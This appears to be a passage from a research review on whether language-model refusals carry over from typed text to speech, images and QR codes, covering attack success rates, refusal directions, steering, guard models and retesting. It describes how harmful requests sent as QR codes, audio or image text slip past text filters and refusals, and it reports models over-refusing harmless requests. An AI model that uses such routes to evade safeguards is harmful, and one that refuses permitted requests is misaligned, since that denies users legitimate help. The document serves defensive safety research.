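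Later training may matter more than the type of encoding. The gap was 29 points for VITA-1.0 but only 2 for its successor, VITA-1.5, though both use continuous vectors. In Yang and colleagues' test, the gap fell from 37 points for Qwen-Audio to 17 for Qwen2-Audio. The commercial models had small gaps in both studies, but the companies' filters may be part of the reason.

### Voices, accents and languages

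OpenAI tested whether a speaker's voice affects refusals by playing GPT-4o the same conversations in three of OpenAI's own synthetic voices and in 27 English voices based on speakers from many countries. It found no difference in how consistently the model refused or complied, but published no rates for this test. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on varied voices to make its behavior consistent across them, so the result may not hold for models without such training.

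Peng and colleagues published rates for each voice. They converted the 246 English requests with different accents and voices, and six volunteers also recorded all of them: a man and a woman from each of three groups (Chinese, Indian and white American). The table gives the attack success rate for six of the models and the average for all twelve:

| Model | Default (US, neutral) | US, male | US, female | British | Indian | Australian | Human speakers |
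|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 8.9% | 11.0% | 11.4% | 7.2% |
| Spirit LM | 27.2% | 28.9% | 28.9% | 39.8% | 38.6% | 40.2% | 26.9% |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.6% | 39.0% | 38.2% | 19.1% | 35.8% | 34.6% | 33.5% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9% | 61.0% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 57.5% |
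| Average of all 12 | 22.1% | 23.5% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 24.5% | 23.8% | 21.5% |

On average, the voice made little difference, and Peng and colleagues describe its effect as minimal. Individual models' rates changed much more. With the British accent, Spirit LM's rate rose by about 13 points and SALMONN-13B's fell by about 20, and the average matched the default voice's only because such large changes cancelled out. These rates don't show whether SALMONN-13B refused more of the requests in a British accent or misunderstood more of them.

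For the two commercial models, the difference between accents is only a few answers. Qwen2-Audio's rate doubled when a male or female American voice replaced the neutral one. Gender is unlikely to be the cause, since the male and female voices produced the same rate, and the human speakers produced almost exactly the same rate as the neutral voice. A tester who tried only one of these synthetic voices could have reported a gap of less than 1 point or more than 8 for the same model, depending on the voice.

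The human recordings also address OpenAI's concern that synthetic speech may not represent real users. The average rate was 21.5% for the volunteers and between 21.9% and 24.5% for the synthetic English voices, so synthetic speech seems to be a reasonable substitute when people read requests clearly. However, the volunteers read from a script, and the published figures average all six, which would hide any differences between speakers. The comparison also didn't cover upset users, noisy rooms, or people who hesitate or correct themselves.

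Translation made a much bigger difference than accent. When the researchers translated the requests into nine languages and converted them to speech, the average attack success rate fell from 22.1% in English to between 6.5% (Russian) and 18.9% (Chinese). They suspect the models had little training in languages other than English. If so, many of the harmless answers would come from misunderstanding, not refusal. But some models became less safe in certain languages. Qwen2-Audio's rate rose from 7% in English to 27% in Portuguese, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 6% to 13% in Arabic.

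Derner and Batistič found the opposite overall pattern with images of text. Unlike them, Peng and colleagues didn't compare the spoken requests with typed translations, so their results can't show whether Qwen2-Audio is worse at refusing harmful requests in Portuguese generally or only when they are spoken.

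## Why refusals learned from text may or may not carry over

Some models refuse spoken or pictured requests about as often as typed ones, and others don't. A model that misreads a request has no reason to refuse it, but misreading can't explain harmful help, since a model has to understand a request to help with it. The usual explanation for harmful help is an argument in four steps:

1. The model recovers the request from the image or the sound.
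2. Recovering a request doesn't guarantee that the model enters the internal state that triggers a refusal.
3. Developers did most refusal training with typed text, so that state depends on how the model represents text.
4. The model represents images and sound differently from text.

If all four claims are true, a model can understand a harmful request and still fail to refuse it. The evidence is stronger for some of the claims than for others.

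### Recovering the request

Refusals learned from text usually carry over to speech and to large, clear writing. They are most likely to fail when a model reads a QR code by sight.

*From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that fetch information from one part of a model's input for use in another. In Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, the heads that matter for transcribing text in a picture overlap with those that retrieve and copy typed text. Further training on transcription mostly changed how strongly the models relied on each head, not which heads they used. Because the models read writing in a picture with some of the same heads they use for typed text, refusals learned from text may carry over, but a model can copy a sentence correctly without recognising that it is harmful.

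### What a refusal direction is

To test whether a model can understand a request without entering the state that triggers refusal, researchers need a way to measure that state. Each layer of a model produces vectors called activations. Researchers send the model typed requests, record the activations at the last token before the answer begins, and sort the requests by whether the model refused. The refusal direction at that layer is the difference between two averages:

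*r* = mean activation (refused) − mean activation (answered)

Suppose activations had only two numbers. If the refused requests average (5, 2) and the answered ones average (1, 2), the refusal direction is the difference, (4, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. To score a new request, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the scaled direction and adds the results. A typed harmful request at (5, 3) scores 5, the same as the average refused request. If the same request arrives as an image and produces (2, 8), it scores 2, much closer to the average answered request, which scores 1.

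Researchers can also add the direction to the model's activations, which makes refusal more likely, or remove it, which suppresses refusal. These interventions are stronger evidence that the direction causes refusal than the score alone, which might only correlate with refusal.

A refusal direction depends on the requests used to compute it. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered, so its direction may partly reflect the subject of the requests. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, compare harmful requests that the model refused with harmful ones that it helped with. This isolates refusal better, but a well-trained model may help with so few plain harmful requests that their average is unreliable.

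### Noticing a risk without refusing

A model can apparently detect something dangerous in its input and still go ahead with the request. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) study what they call cross-modal safety drift, the loss of safety that occurs when a picture makes a harmless typed question risky. In a pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the typed text expressed the harm, compared with 53.3% when the picture did.

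They then examined 200 failures by Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the model seemed to overlook the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the risky part but didn't treat it as a reason for caution. In one case, a user showed the model a picture of a huge number of burgers, said they planned to eat them all within 24 hours on a live stream, and asked for a slogan. The model wrote a cheerful slogan about eating 1,000 burgers, with no health warning.

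These inputs are risky pairs of image and text, not text requests converted into QR codes or speech, so the 63% doesn't measure how often a model would fail to refuse a harmful request in a QR code it understood.

To measure how the refusal state responds, the researchers also paired each of 300 pictures with two typed questions that had the same underlying purpose, one worded in openly harmful terms and the other harmlessly. In both Qwen3-VL-8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, the two versions scored about the same on an axis for meaning but very differently on an axis for refusal. This is what the argument predicts, though a single axis captures only a little of what a model represents about meaning.

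Their evidence about attention is harder to interpret. In the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention that went to typed text, while risky parts of the picture received 3.0% of the attention that went to the image. But an image often takes many more tokens than a short question, so each part of it would tend to get a smaller share anyway.

Changing the activations is a better test. Xiao and colleagues took the model's average activation for harmful typed requests it had refused and subtracted its average activation for risky pairs it had failed to refuse. Adding this difference to the activations for the risky pairs made the model much more likely to refuse them, so it could still refuse them once it received the signal that harmful text normally produces.

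The same signal also generally made the model more likely to refuse ordinary questions about harmless pictures. It was most selective just before the layers that handle refusal (layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma 3 12B), where it affected risky inputs much more than harmless ones. The researchers chose the most selective version for each model and adjusted it using 300 risky examples and 217 harmless ones, without changing the model itself.

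FigStep, a benchmark that puts harmful instructions in an image as writing, is the closest of their tests to a converted request. With the adjusted signal, the attack success rate fell from 28.6% to 8.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 31.8% to 1.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Before the adjustment, the added signal cut Gemma's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images, from 62.8 to 56.0. With the adjustment, the score was 62.3, but this is weak evidence that harmless use is preserved because MM-Vet also supplied the harmless examples for the adjustment. Gemma lost about 1% or less on each of the two other tests of harmless use, which are more convincing.

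### How far refusals depend on text

Developers rarely publish how much of their refusal training used images or sound, so the claim that it was mostly text is partly an assumption. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions* gives a plausible reason for relying on text: unsafe material that combines several kinds of input is harder to collect. Many models therefore get most of their safety from the text model they were built on.

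*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* looks for the neurons that make a model refuse. The researchers disabled individual neurons by replacing their activity with its average on harmless requests, then checked whether the model became less likely to refuse. They repeated the search three times because other neurons can take over when some are disabled. With typed requests, they found 48 to 130 such neurons in each of ten models, under 0.01% of the total. Disabling them cut refusals of similar typed requests by 9 to 33 percentage points. With harmful pictures, the same search found zero to nine neurons per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect.

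Silencing the text neurons was also the only change that consistently reduced refusals when the input included an image. The models apparently rely partly on neurons that can be found using text alone when they refuse a request that comes with an image. Most of the models refuse over 90% of typed harmful requests, so a drop of 9 to 33 points probably leaves many refusals.

Results for sound support the same conclusion. *SARSteer* (2025) describes two failed attempts to build a steering signal from the activations that spoken requests produce, using methods that made sense with typed requests. Because both attempts failed, the researchers derived the signal from text instead.

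*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions* tests whether a refusal direction computed from text also works on images. The direction would have no effect on them if only text could trigger refusals. The researchers, at the University of Trento, computed the direction from about 100 harmful and 100 harmless typed instructions. They then had models caption safe and unsafe images, first normally and then with the direction strengthened.

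Their first attempts caused severe over-refusal. At layer 10 of Gemma 3 4B, strengthening the text-derived direction made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe images. All images share a component that made them score high on this direction, so strengthening it pushed safe and unsafe images alike towards refusal. To remove that component, the researchers averaged the activations for randomly coloured images with no content and subtracted the average. Unsafe images then moved towards the typed requests that the model refused, and safe images towards those it answered.

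The final method, called MARS, strengthens the direction at one layer, and only when the corrected activations already point towards refusal. It also limits the size of the push so that the activations stay within the range that typed requests produce. The arrows show each rate before and after:

| Model | Layer | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | Accuracy on MMMU, a harmless exam with images |
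|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 26 | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 22 | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 25 | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 23 | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22 | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

Refusals of unsafe images rose by 25 to 68 points, but the side effects varied by model. InternVL 3.5 refused one safe image in ten, and Qwen3.5 lost over 12 points on the exam despite refusing almost no safe images. Without the correction for the shared component, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images, so most of the method's selectivity comes from that correction.

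A model that captions an unsafe photograph may be doing nothing wrong, so declining to caption one is different from refusing a harmful request. A second test, on the HADES images, comes closer to testing such refusals because those images contain harmful words as well as pictures. Given a neutral typed instruction, the five models refused between 17% and 65% of these inputs originally and between 59% and 99.5% with MARS. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would wrongly include answers that apologise and then help. But a separate safety classifier also judged more of each model's answers safe with MARS.

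Images can therefore trigger a refusal mechanism learned from text, at least in these five models, but often too weakly to cause a refusal. The claim that refusals depend on text holds only in this weaker form.

### What an image or a recording changes inside the model

Guo and colleagues measured how far a different input form moves the activations. For pairs of inputs with the same meaning, one typed and one including images or sound, they subtracted the typed input's activations from the other's and averaged the differences. They then removed any part of this average that lay along the refusal direction and called the remainder the drift.

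In the two-number example, the typed request is at (5, 3) and the image is at (2, 8), so the image moved the activations by (−3, 5). Without the part along the refusal direction, the drift is (0, 5). Subtracting this drift puts the image at (2, 3), where it still scores 2 for refusal. The subtraction doesn't add any refusal at that layer, so if the model now refuses, later layers must have responded differently to activations that are more like those from text.

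In the three models tested, inputs with more drift had higher attack success rates, and the refusal direction became worse at separating requests the model refused from those it helped with. In the model plotted in the paper, images without text drifted further than any other kind of input. Subtracting the drift generally lowered the attack success rate. It also moved activations in later layers towards refusal, most for harmful requests the model had originally helped with and only slightly for harmless ones. Subtracting too much made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

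A version that adjusts the correction to each input reduced the average attack success rate on Omni-SafetyBench from 65.7% to 20.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. With sound alone, the rate fell from 56.6% to 8.9%. Guo and colleagues used other items in the same benchmark to estimate the drift, so the correction may partly undo that benchmark's way of presenting requests.

These results also suggest that a shortage of unsafe training material with images and sound may not fully explain why refusals fail. The correction involves no new training, while further training of the same model on two collections of image safety data lowered its average only to 36.1% and 56.2%. A shortage of such data may still cause the drift, and better data might remove it, but the model clearly already had some ability to refuse these requests.

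Adding an image can strengthen refusals. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports a test in which adding an image to plainly worded harmful requests stopped ten of them from succeeding and made none succeed. In those ten cases, the model had refused in its first sentence and then given the harmful content anyway, but it kept refusing once the image was added. The effect changed with the format of the request. Images do change the model's state, but the claim that they are represented differently from text isn't enough to predict whether they will strengthen or weaken refusals.

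### The case that refusals should carry over

Models that accept speech learn similar internal representations for the spoken and typed versions of a sentence. If the two become nearly identical, the later layers can't treat them differently, and a model that refuses the typed request should also refuse the spoken one. GPT-4o's scores for typed and spoken requests differed by only a point or two, which fits this view.

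Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, turn this into a mathematical bound. "Alignment" here means that the representations of text and speech match, not that the model is safe. They compare the distributions of internal states that typed and spoken versions of the same requests produce, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the divergence is at most δ, then

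| *A*(speech) − *A*(text) | ≤ √(δ/2)

The same limit applies to the rate of any other kind of answer. If δ is 0.02, the rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points, so a model that gives harmful help in response to 2% of typed requests would do so for at most 12% of spoken ones. If a product transcribes speech perfectly and passes only the text to the model, δ is zero and the rates must be equal. Once δ reaches 2, the limit is 100 points, which allows any difference between the rates.

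The "curse" is that the bound works in both directions. If a disguised request gets past a model's refusals 80% of the time as text, and δ is 0.02, the spoken version must succeed at least 70% of the time. Matching speech more closely to text therefore carries over the weaknesses of text refusals as well as their strengths.

Chen and colleagues tested five models on 100 harmful requests, typed and spoken. They scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1 and separately counted answers that contained no stock refusal phrase. These are the results for plain requests with no disguise:

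| Model | Harmfulness, typed | Harmfulness, spoken | No refusal phrase, typed | No refusal phrase, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 8% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.03 | 0.04 | 5% | 20% |
| InteractiveOmni | 0.07 | 0.09 | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 0.06 | 0.04 | 10% | 27% |

The harmfulness of the answers barely changed with speech, which supports the view that refusals carry over. But all five models used refusal phrases 12 to 18 points less often, which may be because they misheard some requests or gave vague answers. A tester who counted only refusal phrases would have found a large loss of safety, even though the answers were hardly more harmful.

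To estimate the divergence, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish typed requests from spoken ones using the model's activations. The harder the two are to tell apart, the smaller the divergence. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the divergence was large in the early layers and much smaller in the middle and late ones. For plain requests, it could fall below 2, though a value just under 2 provides almost no guarantee.

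The researchers also measured the divergence for three sets of disguised requests. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, it was 0.02, 0.22 and 3.33, and harmfulness fell by 0.09, 0.25 and 0.26 respectively when speech replaced text. Harmfulness fell by almost the same amount for the last two sets although their divergences were very different, so the divergence is a poor guide to how much carries over. In InteractiveOmni, the divergence was above 3 for all three sets, and the spoken versions were much less harmful than the typed ones.

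The researchers say that a small divergence is enough for behaviour to carry over but isn't necessary, so a large one doesn't show that refusals will fail. Their divergence estimates may also be too low, because they reduced each activation to 15 numbers before training the classifier, and discarding information can only make two distributions look more alike. The analysis also doesn't cover alterations to the sound itself, which might increase the divergence between speech and text.

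*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons* tests a related case, writing shown as an image. It compares refusal rates for 472 harmful requests sent as typed text, as writing in an image, and as a picture of the harmful subject. Both image forms came with a neutral typed instruction. Averaged over the ten models, refusal rates were 93% for typed text, 88% for writing in an image and 65% for pictures. Part of the 5-point difference between typed text and writing in an image may come from the change in typed wording. The much larger difference between writing and pictures suggests that refusals carry over better when the model can turn the image into words.

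Models varied widely around the average. Gemma-4-31B refused requests written in an image more often than typed ones (99.5% against 94.5%), while GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused them less often (61.7% against 79.2%). When the researchers paired the writing in an image with an unrelated harmless question, without asking the models to act on the writing, the models still refused between 11% and 60% of the time, compared with 1% to 6% for the question alone.

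### What this predicts for QR codes

None of these studies used QR codes, so the prediction here is an inference. It depends on how the model extracts the text from the code.

If a tool decodes the QR code image, refusals learned from text may apply, unless the model treats tool output differently from a user's message. A tester can check for this by having another tool return the same sentence from a plain text file. If the model refuses the typed request but helps when either tool returns it, the cause is how it treats tool output, not the QR code. If it refuses the sentence from the text file but helps with the one from the QR code, the image in the conversation probably affects its response even after decoding.

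A model that can't read the code has no request to refuse, but it may still decline because the image doesn't give it enough information. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, distinguish this kind of refusal from refusals on safety grounds and refusals with no clear reason. They asked three models questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying image. Instructing the models to refuse when the evidence was insufficient raised refusals by 19 to 45 points, while instructing them to refuse unsafe requests changed refusals by between −2 and +13 points. A tester should therefore record the reason a model gives, because "I can't make out this code" is not evidence about refusal training. If the model refused harmful codes on safety grounds more often than harmless codes of the same size, it would have to be reading more than its transcripts suggest.

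A QR code tests whether refusals carry over from text only if the model reads the code by sight. The four-step argument predicts that such a model will sometimes help with a request in a QR code even though it refuses the same request when typed and can transcribe the code correctly. The case for shared representations predicts almost no difference in refusals between the two formats.

Refusals may carry over less well to QR codes than to writing. QR codes are probably rarer in refusal training, and they have no letters for the model's copying machinery to pick up. A model that decoded one internally might also finish too late to refuse at the first token of its answer. Xiao and colleagues found that layers 19 to 30 of Qwen3-VL-8B are the most involved in refusal, so words that became clear only after those layers might not trigger a refusal at that point. The model might make up for this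 by writing out the decoded sentence while reasoning, and running the same codes with reasoning on and off would show how much that helps.

With a model whose weights are public, researchers could also look at the activations directly. Each explanation makes a prediction that could fail:

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model understands the request but doesn't enter the refusal state | Requests it helps with score as high on the refusal direction as typed requests it refuses |
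| Developers used too little safety data with images or sound | Adding plenty of varied data of that kind leaves the refusal gap unchanged |
| The input form shifts the activations away from text | Subtracting the shift restores no more refusals than subtracting a random vector of the same size |
| Text and the new form share a representation, so refusals carry over | The model helps far more often in the new form, although its activations for the two are nearly identical |
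| The model can't read the request | It transcribes the request correctly in a separate conversation |

Suresh and colleagues used a random vector of matching size as a control, which guards against mistaking a general disturbance for a specific effect. A result against shared representation would also need careful checking. Chen and colleagues' bound is a theorem, so if refusal rates differed by more than it allows, the most likely explanation would be that the estimate of the divergence was too low.

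## How developers try to close the difference

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests in the formats it handles badly. They can also add checks outside the model to catch harmful requests it doesn't refuse.

### One QR code on its way through a product

Suppose a user uploads the request about the tree as a QR code and types nothing. A developer could place a check at four points:

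| Point | What the check works on | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw file | An image of dark and light squares | Detect a QR code, then block it or send it to a decoder |
| Decoded text | "tell me how to cut down a tree" | Classify the sentence as if the user had typed it |
| Inside the model | The model's activations | Make the model refuse, through training or steering |
| Answer | Advice on felling a tree | Classify the advice and block it if necessary |

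When a request is sent only as a QR code, a filter that reads only typed text receives an empty message. If the user adds "Answer the request in this code", the filter receives only that harmless sentence. A more accurate text filter wouldn't help, because the request itself never reaches it. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), a study of ordinary writing in images, notes that such images may bypass text filters for the same reason.

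Software can easily detect a QR code in the raw file, but it must decode the code to tell a harmful request from the harmless one about the tree. Blocking every code would also stop people from asking about menus and train tickets that have QR codes on them.

A check on the model's answer doesn't depend on how the request was sent. Advice on felling a tree is the same kind of text whether the request was typed, spoken or sent as a QR code. The check also doesn't have to decode the QR code or process the speech, because the model has already done that.

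### Decoding or transcribing before moderation

OpenAI reused its text moderation model to check transcripts of what users said to GPT-4o and of its spoken answers. The filter has the same weaknesses as it does on typed text, and transcription errors can cause further mistakes.

Because a transcript leaves out music and the sound of a voice, OpenAI built separate filters to detect music and unauthorised voices in GPT-4o's output. A transcript of a written request converted to speech loses little that matters, because the harm is in the words. But a filter that reads only the words lacks background context, and without it harmless speech can seem harmful. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests whether audio models refuse harmless requests that seem harmful, and several models refused these less often when they also received a written description of the background.

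The equivalent for QR codes is to run a conventional decoder on every uploaded image and moderate the text it finds. This takes little computation and should work on nearly every clean file. Meta's decoder for camera glasses read only two-thirds of the codes in everyday photographs, but a missed code is dangerous only if the model can read it. That is unlikely for a model without tools. A model with tools could crop the photograph, enlarge it and try to decode it again. If that worked, the request would first appear as text in the tool's output, so the developer would have to moderate that output as well as the upload.

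Many QR codes contain a web address, and moderating the address gives little information about the page it leads to. If the model can open the page, the product needs to check the page's text too.

### Safety training with images and audio

Training can strengthen a model's own refusals, which still work when someone runs the model without filters. The closest 2026 evidence that training can close a refusal gap concerns the form of the answer rather than the request. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture and a harmful question, and asked for either a written answer or a location in the picture, marked by a point or a box. For a harmless question such as "Which of these trees is dead?", a model could answer "the birch on the left" or give the four coordinates of a box.

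On three sets of requests, five models refused an average of 63%, 76% and 44% when asked for a written answer, but only 19%, 17% and 13% when asked for a location. The researchers then trained two of the models further. Each training set had only 120 to 300 refusals of harmful requests, along with 1,400 to 2,200 harmless examples and 1,548 ordinary location tasks. These are the refusal rates for Qwen3-VL-8B before and after training to refuse in plain words:

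| Test | Overlap with training | Written answer | Location | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSU (direct harm) | Same source, different items | 78.0% → 92.9% | 9.7% → 96.5% | 68.3 → −3.6 |
| BBQ-V (stereotypes) | Same subject, different dataset | 88.8% → 93.0% | 15.0% → 92.8% | 73.8 → 0.2 |
| Asimov-2.0 (physical safety) | Neither subject nor dataset | 45.7% → 79.9% | 4.9% → 68.9% | 40.8 → 11.0 |

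The difference almost disappeared on the subjects the training covered and shrank by about three-quarters on the one it didn't. The judge counted a box around a clearly irrelevant object as a refusal, so a model that had become worse at finding objects would have looked safer. But this model found objects about as well after the training as before, scoring 65.4% on ordinary location tasks compared with 65.5%.

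Over-refusal rose by different amounts on different tests. Each trained model refused at most 5.3% of harmless requests similar to the training examples. On MOSSBench, a separate set of harmless requests that look dangerous, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate rose from 15.3% to 24.7%.

Shayegani and colleagues also varied the training data. When the safety examples asked only for written answers, Qwen3-VL-8B refused at most 3% of harmful location requests on any of the three tests, less than before training. This is probably because the training data still included ordinary location tasks, in which the model always complies. When the safety examples asked only for locations, refusals rose in both forms, but over-refusal on MOSSBench reached 55%. When trained without the harmless safety examples, the model refused every harmless location request in the BBQ-V control set.

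If input forms behave like the answer forms in this experiment, a developer who wants a model to refuse harmful QR codes should train it on a mix of harmful and harmless codes. This is an extrapolation, because refusals learned from typed text already carry over to speech in many models, while in this experiment refusals learned with written answers didn't carry over to locations at all.

Other training methods differ widely in how often they lead models to refuse harmless requests. Shayegani and colleagues cite *SafeGRPO* (2025), which reports that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21% of harmless MOSSBench requests before further training, 64% after training with one earlier method, and 95% after training with another. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) reports results for models trained on threatening images paired with neutral questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, refused 1.8% of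 ordinary image questions after this training, compared with 12.7% after training on VLGuard, a set of image safety examples.

A model can also ask what the user means before deciding. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trained a model to do this and penalised it for refusing harmless requests. Its over-refusal rate on MOSSBench was 19.7%, compared with 24.6% for the original model. Without the penalty, the over-refusal rate was 33.5% and accuracy on a separate safety test was slightly lower (79.0% against 79.6%). So safety training doesn't have to increase over-refusal, at least on that benchmark.

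Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt is easier than training but less reliable. In Shayegani and colleagues' test, a general instruction to refuse dangerous or unethical requests raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of BBQ-V location requests from 41% to 67%, but VisionReasoner-7B stayed below 5% on all three tests. A second instruction, which also gave the models placeholder coordinates to return when refusing, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmless VLSU questions that asked for written answers from 0% to 43.7%. *AOR-Bench* similarly found that safety prompts generally made audio models refuse more often. Steering with a refusal direction also avoids retraining, but *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions* found that it can make a model refuse safe images.

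### Checking models that accept several input forms

A checking model can judge an image or a recording directly, without a transcript. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes two such models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. Both accept text, images, video, audio and combinations of them. They label the input safe or unsafe, name the kind of violation and write an explanation.

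The researchers assembled the training data mostly from existing safety datasets:

| Form | Training items |
|---|---|
| Text | 149,034 |
| Video | 60,340 |
| Audio | 23,617 |
| Images | 14,679 |
| Images with text | 2,240 |

The datasets used to train OmniGuard add up to about 250,000 examples, though the paper's text gives the total only as over 210,000. The audio consists of 13,617 English clips from MuTox, a dataset for detecting toxic speech, and 10,000 written prompts that the researchers converted with text-to-speech. None of the datasets is a collection of QR codes. Other AI models wrote an explanation for each label, and OmniGuard learned to produce the label and the explanation.

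The explanations seem to have helped. Training with them gave an F1 score of 65.8% on audio, compared with 63.7% for training on labels alone. On the 350 spoken questions from Yang and colleagues' study, the version trained with explanations was more accurate than the original Qwen model, while the version trained only on labels was less accurate. All of those questions are harmful, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

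F1 combines two measures of a checker. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Recall, *R*, is the share of harmful items that the checker flags. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose 20 of 100 items are harmful, and a checker flags 24 items, 16 of them correctly. Its precision is 67%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 73%. A checker that flagged nothing would be right about 80 of the 100 items but would have an F1 of zero. In the researchers' tests, Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed to check conversations about images, not images alone, labelled every image safe. Its average accuracy was 64% and its F1 was zero.

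To test whether safety training carries over between forms, Zhu and colleagues trained four versions of OmniGuard, each without one of the four main forms. The "unseen" score for audio comes from the version trained without audio, and the "seen" score is the average score of the versions trained with it.

| Form | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1% | 84.7% | −3.4 |
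| Images | 78.3% | 76.8% | −1.5 |
| Video | 78.9% | 76.6% | −2.3 |
| Audio | 64.6% | 65.1% | +0.5 |

Leaving a form out of training lowered scores by at most 3.4 points, and it didn't lower the audio score at all. The researchers attribute the audio result to the version trained without text, which is one of the versions averaged into the "seen" score. That version did worse on WildGuardMix-TTS, a test made by converting written prompts to speech, and this lowered the average. They conclude that training on written requests also helps a checker judge the same kind of request when spoken. The explanation is plausible, but the difference is only half a point and the paper gives no margin of error.

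The original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 54.8% on the same two audio tests, so most of the improvement on audio seems to come from safety training on other forms of input. That training carries over only if the original model already understands speech. Similarly, training a checker to recognize harmful written requests wouldn't help it catch them in QR codes if it can't read the codes.

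Several of the published numbers should be read with caution. The paper gives average F1 scores of 81.8% for seen forms and 79.4% for unseen ones, but these match the table only if audio is left out. With audio, the averages are 77.5% and 75.8%. The text scores in this test are higher than the 77.2% that OmniGuard-7B gets in the main results after training on every form, and the paper doesn't explain why. It also lists the same number of test and training items for each of the three image datasets. If they are the same items, the image scores are too high, though the matching counts may be a mistake in the table.

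The main results also can't be used to calculate a gap between typed and spoken requests, because the written and spoken WildGuardMix tests can't have used the same items with the same labels. OmniGuard-7B has an F1 of 78.6% on the written test and 87.8% on the spoken one. Together with the accuracy figures, these scores imply that at most 22% of the written items were harmful, compared with at least 39% of the spoken items.

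OmniGuard's main drawback is delay, because it writes an explanation as well as a verdict. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a newer checker on 181,000 samples of text, images, video and audio, and rewarded it for reasoning briefly. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark of such checkers, introduces three more, made by further training general multimodal models, so the approach isn't tied to one base model.

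### Checks on the answer

A check that reads only the answer works the same way for every form of input, but it depends on the form of the output. A spoken answer must first be transcribed, and an answer that marks a box in a picture consists of four numbers, which can't be judged without the picture and the question. A written answer can also be too short to judge. "Yes, from the left side" might be harmless or dangerous, depending on the request. Giving the checker the whole conversation solves this, but the checker must then be able to interpret the QR code or recording as well.

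The check also has to finish before the user gets the answer, or interrupt the answer partway through. OpenAI's voice classifier for GPT-4o runs while the model is speaking and ends the conversation if the model's voice isn't an approved one. In internal tests it caught every meaningful deviation, but OpenAI acknowledged that it ended more non-English conversations than necessary.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes two safeguards for image generation. First, a language model refuses requests that break policy. Then a multimodal model trained to reason about safety checks the text and images that go into the generator and the picture that comes out. OpenAI tested GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of its two new generators, with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The result was a safe image in 77.0% of cases, the safeguards blocked the request or the image in 21.9%, and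 an unsafe image got through in 1.09%. The safeguards stopped about 95% of the attempts that didn't end in a safe image, but only 78% of such attempts when the prompts were about wrongdoing.

This system decides whether to make or show a picture, which is a different task from deciding whether a model should answer a harmful request sent as a QR code. But it does show that a company can run a multimodal checker in a large consumer product. The results cover only prompts meant to break the rules, so they don't show how often the system blocks harmless ones.

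### Retesting after a fix

After a fix, a red team sends the same paired requests again in every form, with the same judge and settings, and compares the results before and after. The attack success rate for QR codes isn't enough by itself, because it can fall for the wrong reasons. In this invented example, every row after the first is a possible result of the same retest, with the product's filters switched off:

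| Result | Harmful help, typed | Harmful help, QR code | Harmless codes refused | Codes read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 4% | 15% | 2% | 90% |
| The model refuses harmful codes | 4% | 5% | 3% | 90% |
| The model refuses most codes | 4% | 1% | 70% | 90% |
| The model reads fewer codes | 4% | 4% | 2% | 25% |
| Typed refusals got worse | 14% | 15% | 2% | 90% |

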